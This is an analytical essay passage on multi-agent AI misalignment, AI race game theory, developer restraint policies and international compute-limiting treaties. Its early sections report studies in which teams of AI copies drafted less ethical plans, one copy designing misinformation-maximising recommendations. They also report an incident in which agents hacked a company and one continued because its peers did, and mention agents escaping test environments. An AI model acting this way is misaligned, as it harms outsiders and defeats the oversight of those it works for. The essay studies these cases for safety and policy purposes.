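A separate AI graded each business proposal from 1 to 7, using principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. On average, the teams scored higher than the single copies for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics. The ethics gap was partly because single copies refused the task more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, also rated the single copies higher for ethics, at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams.

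The teams' records suggest why. Managers split each task into small parts, and the copies working on financial projections or web searches didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When a copy did raise concerns, the others sometimes ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In a software task, one copy devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible because it attracted more views. Another copy approved the plan even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

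The gap was much smaller for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two of the three kinds of task. The table gives the difference in ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The researchers found little or no gap between working alone and working in a team for two OpenAI models, although one of them scored low on ethics even alone. So working in a team doesn't always make AI less ethical, and better training can sometimes prevent the decline. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

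It is also unclear whether the teams disobeyed. The clients asked for profitable plans and received them. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the teams may have been better aligned with their clients than the single copies were, but they gave less weight to the outsiders whom Anthropic had trained Claude to consider.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested how far AIs follow a majority. They simulated groups of AI agents, typically 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opposing opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen copy learned what the others thought and stated its own opinion. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that a copy would choose the first opinion nearly always followed the same formula:

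P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly the model conforms, and h measures its own preference for the first opinion. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For example, if β is 2, h is 0.1 and the group is evenly divided, a copy chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion (m = −0.8), it chooses the first about 6% of the time. The group can therefore keep an opinion that each member would be inclined to reject on its own.

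This happened when groups using Google's Gemma 3 model considered whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. Groups that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification, but nearly all those that started with 90% favouring biological sex stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewables. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

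De Marzo and colleagues also found that outsiders could push a group into the opposite opinion, and that the group would not change back after they left. They describe the number of outsiders needed as small, but in their main example they added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, which would be a large infiltration in practice. They also use "aligned" in an unusual sense, to mean only that an agent follows its model's own preference, which may not be what its owner wants.

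However, conformity can matter outside such experiments. Großmann quotes an agent from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but noted that its peers were doing it and decided to continue.

Großmann admits that none of the studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore can't show that perfectly aligned AIs would form a misaligned group. They do show that developers can't assume a team of copies will behave as well as a single copy does when tested alone.

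The example of the ten companies is a clearer argument, because every AI in it obeys perfectly and all the owners still lose. The argument depends on the AIs serving different owners. If all ten served everyone's interests equally, each would advise against going ahead, because doing so produces 3 units of benefit and 10 units of harm to the group. They could still fail through misunderstandings, but they would no longer have a reason to harm one another. So direct alignment, which is unfortunately the kind that owners will pay for, doesn't carry over from individuals to the group. Social alignment has a much better chance of doing so.

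### Are these just ordinary political problems?

Tyranny, harmful competition and governments that ignore the poor are much older than AI. Großmann discusses the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on people and institutions. On this view, solving alignment would leave us with familiar problems, and obedient AI would help us solve them. For instance, it could help governments negotiate agreements and detect cheating, or design better ways for AIs to cooperate.

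The ten companies would have a reason to use it this way, because an agreement to hold back would improve each company's result from −7 to 0. But any company that broke the agreement would gain 2 units, so the others would need some way to enforce it. And if the instability harmed the public instead of the companies, each company would gain 3 units by going ahead and would have no reason to agree to stop, so somebody would have to represent the public.

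Alignment would also make laws about AI easier to enforce. Korinek and Balwit describe "social alignment by extension", in which society sets rules for AI operators, who then make their systems comply. This works only if operators obey society and AIs obey operators, so the reply is right that alignment is a precondition for solving these problems politically.

But AI may also weaken the institutions that are supposed to solve them. Citizens have resisted bad governments partly by refusing to work, pay or fight, and obedient AI makes each of these refusals less effective. Großmann makes a similar point in answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that institutions change in response to new abilities and incentives, and that this can create new risks. If obedient AI changes how politics works, we can't assume that politics will deal with it as well as it dealt with earlier technologies.

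Step 5 of the objection is therefore right that aligning one system doesn't by itself make AI beneficial, and the same is true of aligning every system. But an unaligned AI could cause a catastrophe against everyone's wishes, whereas obedient AI would cause one only if somebody gave a harmful order or people failed to agree on something better. Obedience therefore probably makes a good outcome more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

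A developer who justifies capabilities work by promising alignment later therefore needs to show that both alignment methods and institutions will be ready in time. The promise about institutions is harder to make, because the developer can do its own alignment research but can't reform governments on its own. Even if alignment research finishes on schedule, capabilities work may have left governments too little time to prepare.

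## If others will build it anyway, does one developer's restraint matter?

Governments need time to prepare, and a developer could give them some by slowing down. Many people at AI companies reply that this would achieve little, because other developers would build the same systems anyway. The same premise is part of the many-developers objection, which is an argument against the work they are defending.

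### One premise, two conclusions

Step 2 of the objection is that other developers will go on building. This helps to show that aligning your own system isn't enough, but it also seems to show that your own restraint is useless. A person can consistently believe both conclusions, because if nothing you do affects other developers, they will be just as dangerous whether you align your system or never build it.

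In the earlier example of eleven equally risky developers, perfectly aligning the leader's system cut the ten-year chance of disaster from 67% to 63%. The chance would also have been 63% if the leader had built nothing, because ten risky developers remain in both cases. So anyone who calls restraint pointless because of the other ten should accept that alignment achieves equally little. The later-alignment justification then fails, because it relies on alignment to make the work acceptable. The developer would have to argue instead that its work makes no difference.

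Few developers want to say that. They hope their methods will spread, or their aligned systems will protect other people. But a company with that much influence over its rivals' safety probably has some influence over their speed too.

The two conclusions also need different versions of the premise. The objection requires only that others eventually build systems of similar power. It holds even if those systems arrive five years later, provided nobody has used the five years to prepare. The conclusion that restraint is useless requires that those systems arrive at about the same time, and be about as dangerous, whatever this developer does.

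That is a much stronger claim, and some evidence counts against it. Followers reconstruct the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so a leader that stopped would leave them less to copy. Christiano and his critic estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI closer by between one and sixteen weeks. These were guesses, but even the lowest would mean that one company changed the date for everybody.

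### The case for staying at the frontier

The fullest recent statement of the case is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" where a careful company raises its rivals' standards. The company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

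There is good evidence that this kind of influence exists. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger model, so this success doesn't show that a company has to lead in capabilities to raise standards.

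The best models are also the most useful ones for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. A company that left the frontier could still study open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best, but it would lose the chance to study a frontier model during training or to examine unreleased systems.

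Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also admits a "real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, but being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Critics think Anthropic has handled this tension badly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026. Some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence draws others in, while the safety standards it pulls them towards are still far too low. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can raise standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace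 the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic with an example. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the decisive AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Anthropic would then make a good future less likely by stopping alone.

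The example leaves out two things. Anthropic might stay in the race and lose it, and its presence might make everyone hurry. Let q be the chance that it finishes first if it stays, and x the amount by which its presence lowers everybody's chance of a good outcome. The chances are then:

If it stays: 0.6 + 0.2q − x

If it leaves: 0.6

Staying is better only if x is less than 0.2q, because the company has to win to bring the benefit, but its presence does harm whoever wins. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the company should leave if its presence worsens the world's odds by more than about seven percentage points. Nobody knows whether the harm is that large.

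A company is also a poor judge of whether it deserves the 80%. If three companies each consider themselves the safest, all three will stay, and at least two will be wrong.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

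Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and explains why in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It accepts the premise of the many-developers objection and uses it as a reason to promise less.

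The change to Anthropic's policy may be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic's current promises depend on its competitors. The first two rows of the table cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that plausibly help double the pace of AI progress.

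| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
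| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The many-developers objection applies to the situation in the last row. A competitor two months behind could rule out the first promise, and a single careless competitor rules out the second. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

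An unconditional promise would let a careless rival take the lead by ignoring it. A conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful, since Anthropic offers to match them. But the offer applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful, so two careful companies can't rely on it to restrain each other while a third is reckless.

OpenAI also argues against acting alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising its own framework in August, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. In November its leaders proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they reason that a laboratory that holds back by itself can fall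 behind. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

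The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If yours rushes and gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival gets there first, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%.

We can compare the choices by giving a future led by your country a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future led by the rival is worth v, between 0 and 1, and a shared future is worth the average of 1 and v, (1 + v)/2.

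Suppose first that the rival rushes. If you rush and win, your expected result is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If you hold back, it is 0.4v, which can't be more than 0.4. So rushing is the better choice in this case.

Now suppose that the rival holds back. Rushing still gives you 0.5, but holding back gives you:

0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45 × (1 + v)

This is more than 0.5 whenever v is greater than 1/9, so rushing is the better choice only if you think a future led by your rival would be less than a ninth as good as one led by you.

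If both countries have a v above 1/9, this is a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter wants to stay if the others will. Similarly, it is stable for both countries to hold back, but it is also stable for both to rush. If both have a v below 1/9 and an equal chance of winning, they are in a true prisoner's dilemma and both will rush, so hatred between rivals can be enough to prevent them from both holding back.

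Even in a stag hunt, you need some confidence that the other side will cooperate. The table shows your results when v is 0.5 and the two countries are equally likely to win if both rush.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

On these figures, you should hold back if you think there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will too. If you were certain to win a race, that threshold would rise to 63%, because you would have less to fear from racing. This helps to explain why saying "they will never stop" can be dangerous. Carlsmith warns that each side may hear the other say it, lose confidence that the other will hold back, and rush.

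One government's disbelief in the risk can be enough to make both sides race. If a government thinks the chance of extinction is zero in every case, it expects the full payoff of 1 from rushing while its rival holds back, and less from holding back too. It also does better by rushing if its rival rushes. It gains nothing from an agreement that both should hold back, because it sees no disaster to avoid. A cautious rival that knows this should expect it to rush and, on the figures above, should then rush too.

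The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will think this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects will never have enough computing power to reach the frontier, so the beliefs of a few leading companies and governments matter far more. The leaders of several American companies now say publicly that they support slowing down. If they mean it, outright denial is less of a problem among them.

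Carlsmith also mentions that your rushing may add to the danger from the rival's rushing. Suppose that both countries finish their systems, either system could cause extinction, and the two risks are independent. The chance that humanity survives both is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If you rush and win, the expected value is 0.2, while holding back still gives you 0.4v. Holding back is therefore better whenever v is above 0.5, even though the rival is rushing.

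The many-developers objection describes a world where each additional developer of unreliable systems adds another chance of disaster. A developer that accepts the objection but isn't sure of aligning its own system therefore has a stronger reason for restraint. "Others will build it anyway" is a good excuse only if the first system to arrive determines the outcome, or if all the systems would fail together.

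### How a race reduces safety

The best-known formal model of such races is *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in the model has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's s is the chance that its AI avoids disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

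Suppose that the leader's capability is 1.3, the runner-up's is 1.0, both know this, and neither gets anything from the other's victory. The runner-up can cut its safety to zero and score 1.0. The most safety the leader can choose and still be sure of winning is 0.3, which also gives it a score of 1.0, assuming that it wins ties. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it and still have a small chance of avoiding disaster. So the leader wins with a 70% risk of disaster, and its safety level equals its lead.

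The result is better if the teams mind losing less. Suppose the runner-up values a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own (v = 0.5 in Carlsmith's example). The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6, twice as high, because the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly safe winner than win with a dangerous system.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and only winning counts.

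| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two are likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how they compare. Teams that know they are evenly matched cut their safety to almost nothing. A team that knows it is far ahead can't offset this on average, because its safety can't go above 1.

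In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous people played companies competing for technological supremacy. In each of at least five rounds, they chose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Participants took more risks when they fell behind. A game between strangers is very different from competition between real companies, but the result suggests that a leader's caution may do little to make a losing rival more cautious.

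The model has serious limits. In it, teams choose how safe to be only once and can't react to one another. Extra safety also always slows them down, although in practice some alignment methods have made products better. Most importantly, the race ends when one team wins, and no second developer comes along six months later, so the model leaves out the danger that the many-developers objection describes.

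### When safer AI makes companies race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two companies can react. At every moment, each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle. The model assumes no danger below that level, but above it a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

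In the simplest version, the yearly risk above the safe level is a constant, h. Let G be the yearly growth in each company's profits when both develop at full speed, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the companies keep pace with safety instead of racing, they give up (1 − g) × G of growth each year. Both are therefore better off keeping pace only if:

h ≥ (1 − g) × G

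For example, if G is 20% and safety research moves at half of full speed, the cut-off is a yearly risk of 10%. At a yearly risk of 12%, both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety, and if they do, there is no disaster. If researchers then make AI above the safe level a third less dangerous, so that the yearly risk h falls from 12% to 8%, both companies prefer to race, and the chance of disaster within ten years rises from zero to about 55%. This resembles the dangerous valley, since partial success makes the companies less careful.

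Other safety work has the opposite effect. If researchers increase g from a half to three-quarters, the cut-off falls to 5%, and both companies again prefer to keep pace even at a risk of 8%. So the effect of alignment research depends on whether it raises the level that people can safely handle or only makes exceeding that level less dangerous.

The companies may still race even if they prefer to keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and keeping pace are both stable, much as in the stag hunt. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

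They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company with a secret model can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the earlier model, knowledge increased the danger, but the teams had no chance to respond. Leading companies can see each other's releases and change their plans within months, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

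The model still leaves out the main argument that companies give for staying at the frontier, because safety research in it advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If a frontier company's research raises g for everybody, its presence could make restraint more likely. The company would have to show that this effect is larger than the pressure it puts on its rivals.

### Slowing down while ahead, or dropping out

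Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of restraint that a developer can practise alone. The developer can "burn a lead", which means slowing down for safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it.

Anthropic has given up part of its lead at least twice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. In November 2026 it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment work and protect its weights from theft. According to Nolan, it is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, although Amodei wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Its shares rose by about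 7% after the announcement, so investors at least didn't treat a short delay as a disaster.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, somebody would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given independent evaluators employee-like access, which may eventually settle such questions.

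Even if the delay is entirely real, a developer can gain very little time by using up its lead. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a six-week delay uses about 70% of the lead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is at most about a ninth of that. No company has a long enough lead to provide the rest, so a delay of a year or two would require several developers to slow down together.

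One developer's restraint can still help bring this about. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, which it says hurt its competitive position. When two leaders each slow down by six weeks, neither falls behind the other, and both gain six weeks for safety work. We don't know whether either company influenced the other. Both had just seen AI agents break out of test environments, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry attributed earlier pauses to the employees' petition. But each pause makes it harder for the other company to claim that its rival will never stop.

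If a developer drops out, its own systems no longer add to the danger, and it can stay out as long as it wants. The race also has one fewer team. The table for Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives a risk of 53% with three fully informed teams and 42% with two. The developer could keep publishing safety research, with more staff free to work on it, but it would have less money for computing power. If it had been the most careful developer, the race would continue among less careful ones.

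Developers may also drop out for reasons that don't depend on what rivals do. Carlsmith mentions developers who refuse to risk destroying humanity themselves, even if someone else will do it anyway, or who want to follow the policy they hope everyone in their position would follow. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise depends solely on the company's own judgement.

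Between these options, a company could deliberately stay in second place, keeping much of its influence without pushing the frontier forward. This is attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. It is less attractive in the older model, where a close runner-up forces the leader to cut back on safety. The company would have to stay far enough behind that the leader didn't feel threatened, and say publicly that it meant to stay there.

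## What strategies follow if alignment alone is not enough?

A developer acting alone can slow only its own work. If the many-developers objection is right, somebody also has to change what other developers build, how they build it, or how much harm their systems can do. The main proposals differ in which premise of the objection they would make false.

| Strategy | Premise it attacks | What it needs | How it is most likely to fail |
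|---|---|---|---|
| Collective restraint | Step 2: others go on building | Agreement between the United States and China, and a way to check compliance | Hidden projects, or new algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Rules for every developer | Step 3: others need not use the method | Regulators with legal powers and a method worth requiring | Developers beyond the regulators' reach |
| Selective development | Step 4: nobody prevents the harm | The ability to tell protective technology from dangerous technology in advance | "Protective" work that turns out to help attackers |
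| Cheap, public alignment | Step 3: some developers will not use the method | Methods that strangers can apply at little cost | Developers who don't want what the method provides |

### An agreement to stop

*Capability restraint* means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the advance of AI capabilities. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that companies within a single country could practise it together. The law would require each company to show a neutral regulator why a potentially dangerous step was safe, and to get approval before taking it. The regulator wouldn't need any AI of its own, just as America's Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

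Rival states have no neutral regulator to turn to. If the United States asked an international agency to approve a new system, the agency would have to study the methods behind it, and some of its staff might be working for China. Any method they leaked could speed up a hidden Chinese project, so the agreement would protect people for less time. The two states could share their methods openly, but then the leader would lose its advantage. Or they could give up on approvals and stop developing more capable systems.

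The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, wants AI developers to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

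A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They think this one is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

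They also want the ban to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused. If a country openly built a forbidden system, the coalition could disrupt the project. Carlsmith warns that this kind of enforcement could start a war between great powers.

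Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to this. Carlsmith thinks people give up on the idea too quickly, because political will can change as the danger becomes more obvious. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

But if governments wait for political will, limits on training may come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control what people run as well as what they train. They thought their treaty would probably have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025. By November 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a leading closed model in simulated cyberattacks. A treaty could prevent people from training its successors, but it couldn't recall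 the copies people had already downloaded.

### Checking compliance by counting chips

Neither government would trust the other's word, so an agreement depends on verification. Chips are the obvious thing to check, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to copy those machines.

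Inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a known data centre were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that would record random samples of the data passing between chips. Both sides would examine the taps in advance. It also proposes sensors to measure the chips' power use. If a company said it was only answering customers' questions but its chips drew more power than that work needs, inspectors would have a reason to look closer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds partial re-running, in which inspectors repeat some of the work a company has declared and check that they get the same results. If 1% of the declared pieces of work are false, inspectors who re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

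Re-running can't reveal a data centre that nobody has declared. The draft treaty would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴. A hundred such groups, linked over the internet, could reach it in about a week if slow connections didn't hold them back. In practice the connections would slow them a great deal. However, researchers are getting better at training one model across many sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the core weakness of any rule that exempts small clusters.

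Chips already sold are another difficulty. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have to trace old ones through sales records, electricity use and spying. Each side would suspect the other of hiding some.

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Carlsmith uses this rate to estimate that a hidden project with 1% of the leader's computing power would catch up about four and a half years after the leader stopped. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, when fewer people could run experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again. The Soviet Union set a discouraging precedent by running a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after agreeing to ban such weapons. Carlsmith concludes that control of chips could make a pause reliable for at least a few years but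 probably not for decades.

### What restraint could cost

One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint is that it could concentrate power. An organisation that enforces a worldwide halt has to be stronger than everybody who would gain from breaking it, and its leaders could misuse that strength. The danger is greater if states merge their AI work into a single project, or if one country holds the others back by force. Reliably detecting secret work on algorithms would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than chip inspections.

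Scher and colleagues answer that continuing the race would be worse, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. This seems right during the halt, since an agency that only forbids large training runs has no superintelligence to misuse. It is less convincing after the halt, because one of their suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a globally monitored AI development project, and whoever ran that project would hold the power that the treaty had kept out of private hands.

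Restraint could also help authoritarian governments. An agreement might in principle freeze every country where it is, but Carlsmith thinks that in practice democracies could easily give up some or all of their lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a one-sided pause wouldn't have to be long to erase that lead. Carlsmith criticises safety advocates for being unwilling to admit this risk, although Scher and colleagues do list the loss of America's lead among their treaty's drawbacks.

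A pause can build up an overhang too. If governments stopped large training runs for five years but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective training when the pause ended. AI capabilities could then jump before society had a chance to adjust to the steps in between. Banning research on algorithms as well would reduce the overhang, but inspectors would find that part of the treaty hardest to check.

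Even a perfect pause delays whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% that something other than AI permanently ruins humanity's future. Suppose a safe superintelligence would remove both risks. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's future, another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the cut has to be more than 0.75 points. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a pause would easily meet both thresholds, though later ones might not. If the remaining risk were falling by less than 0.1 points a year, waiting would be more dangerous than going ahead, so he objects to advocates who would lift a ban only after something close to proof of safety.

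### Rules for every developer

Governments would need power over developers even after someone published a reliable alignment method, because a careless company could still ignore it. If no aligned AI had carried out a pivotal act, and defenders couldn't be sure of stopping every attack, only the law would protect everyone else from that company, so inspectors would have to find and stop unsafe projects just as they would without the method.

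This argument can be extended to conclude that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should work on regulation and leave alignment to the companies, which want obedient products anyway. A government that can keep dangerous AI from every careless developer can also keep it from the careful ones, which amounts to a pause. Regulation is therefore necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and if it lasts, it could be enough without a solution to alignment.

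In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since power stations reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. Casper also thinks people following the best safety practices of their time are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He would prioritize strengthening governments' technical staff, making companies more accountable and preparing for disasters.

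A good reason to continue alignment research even with regulation is that regulators need something to require. If a working method exists, they can order developers to use it, and a developer that complies loses only the cost of using it. If none exists, a rule against unsafe superintelligence amounts to a ban on superintelligence, which every ambitious company and government has a reason to evade and which has to last until a method is found. Regulators have no such method now. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

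Rules also reduce risk only from the developers they bind. In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, which added up to 63% over ten years. If regulators could bind eight of the ten and cut each one's yearly risk to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 25%. But the two developers they can't reach would together have an 18% chance of causing a disaster even if the other eight posed no risk, so stricter rules at home would achieve little more.

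One reader of Casper's essay doubted that institutions will be a problem forever, because AI much smarter than people could solve most coordination problems. The difficult period might then last a few decades at most. That would make permanent rules unnecessary, but a few decades is still much longer than the months that separate developers today.

### Developing protective technologies first

A government could also restrict only the most dangerous systems and help people build the most useful ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* criticises earlier plans for an international AI project because most would give the project control of all frontier development, including AI that makes people safer. Forethought would give the project a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce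 some other potentially catastrophic technology such as an engineered pathogen.

Forethought treats automated AI research as the most worrying ability because it could leave governments little time to respond. Only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so the project could test their models periodically during training and place supervisors on their staff. Companies could still earn a great deal from AI that does other things, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban.

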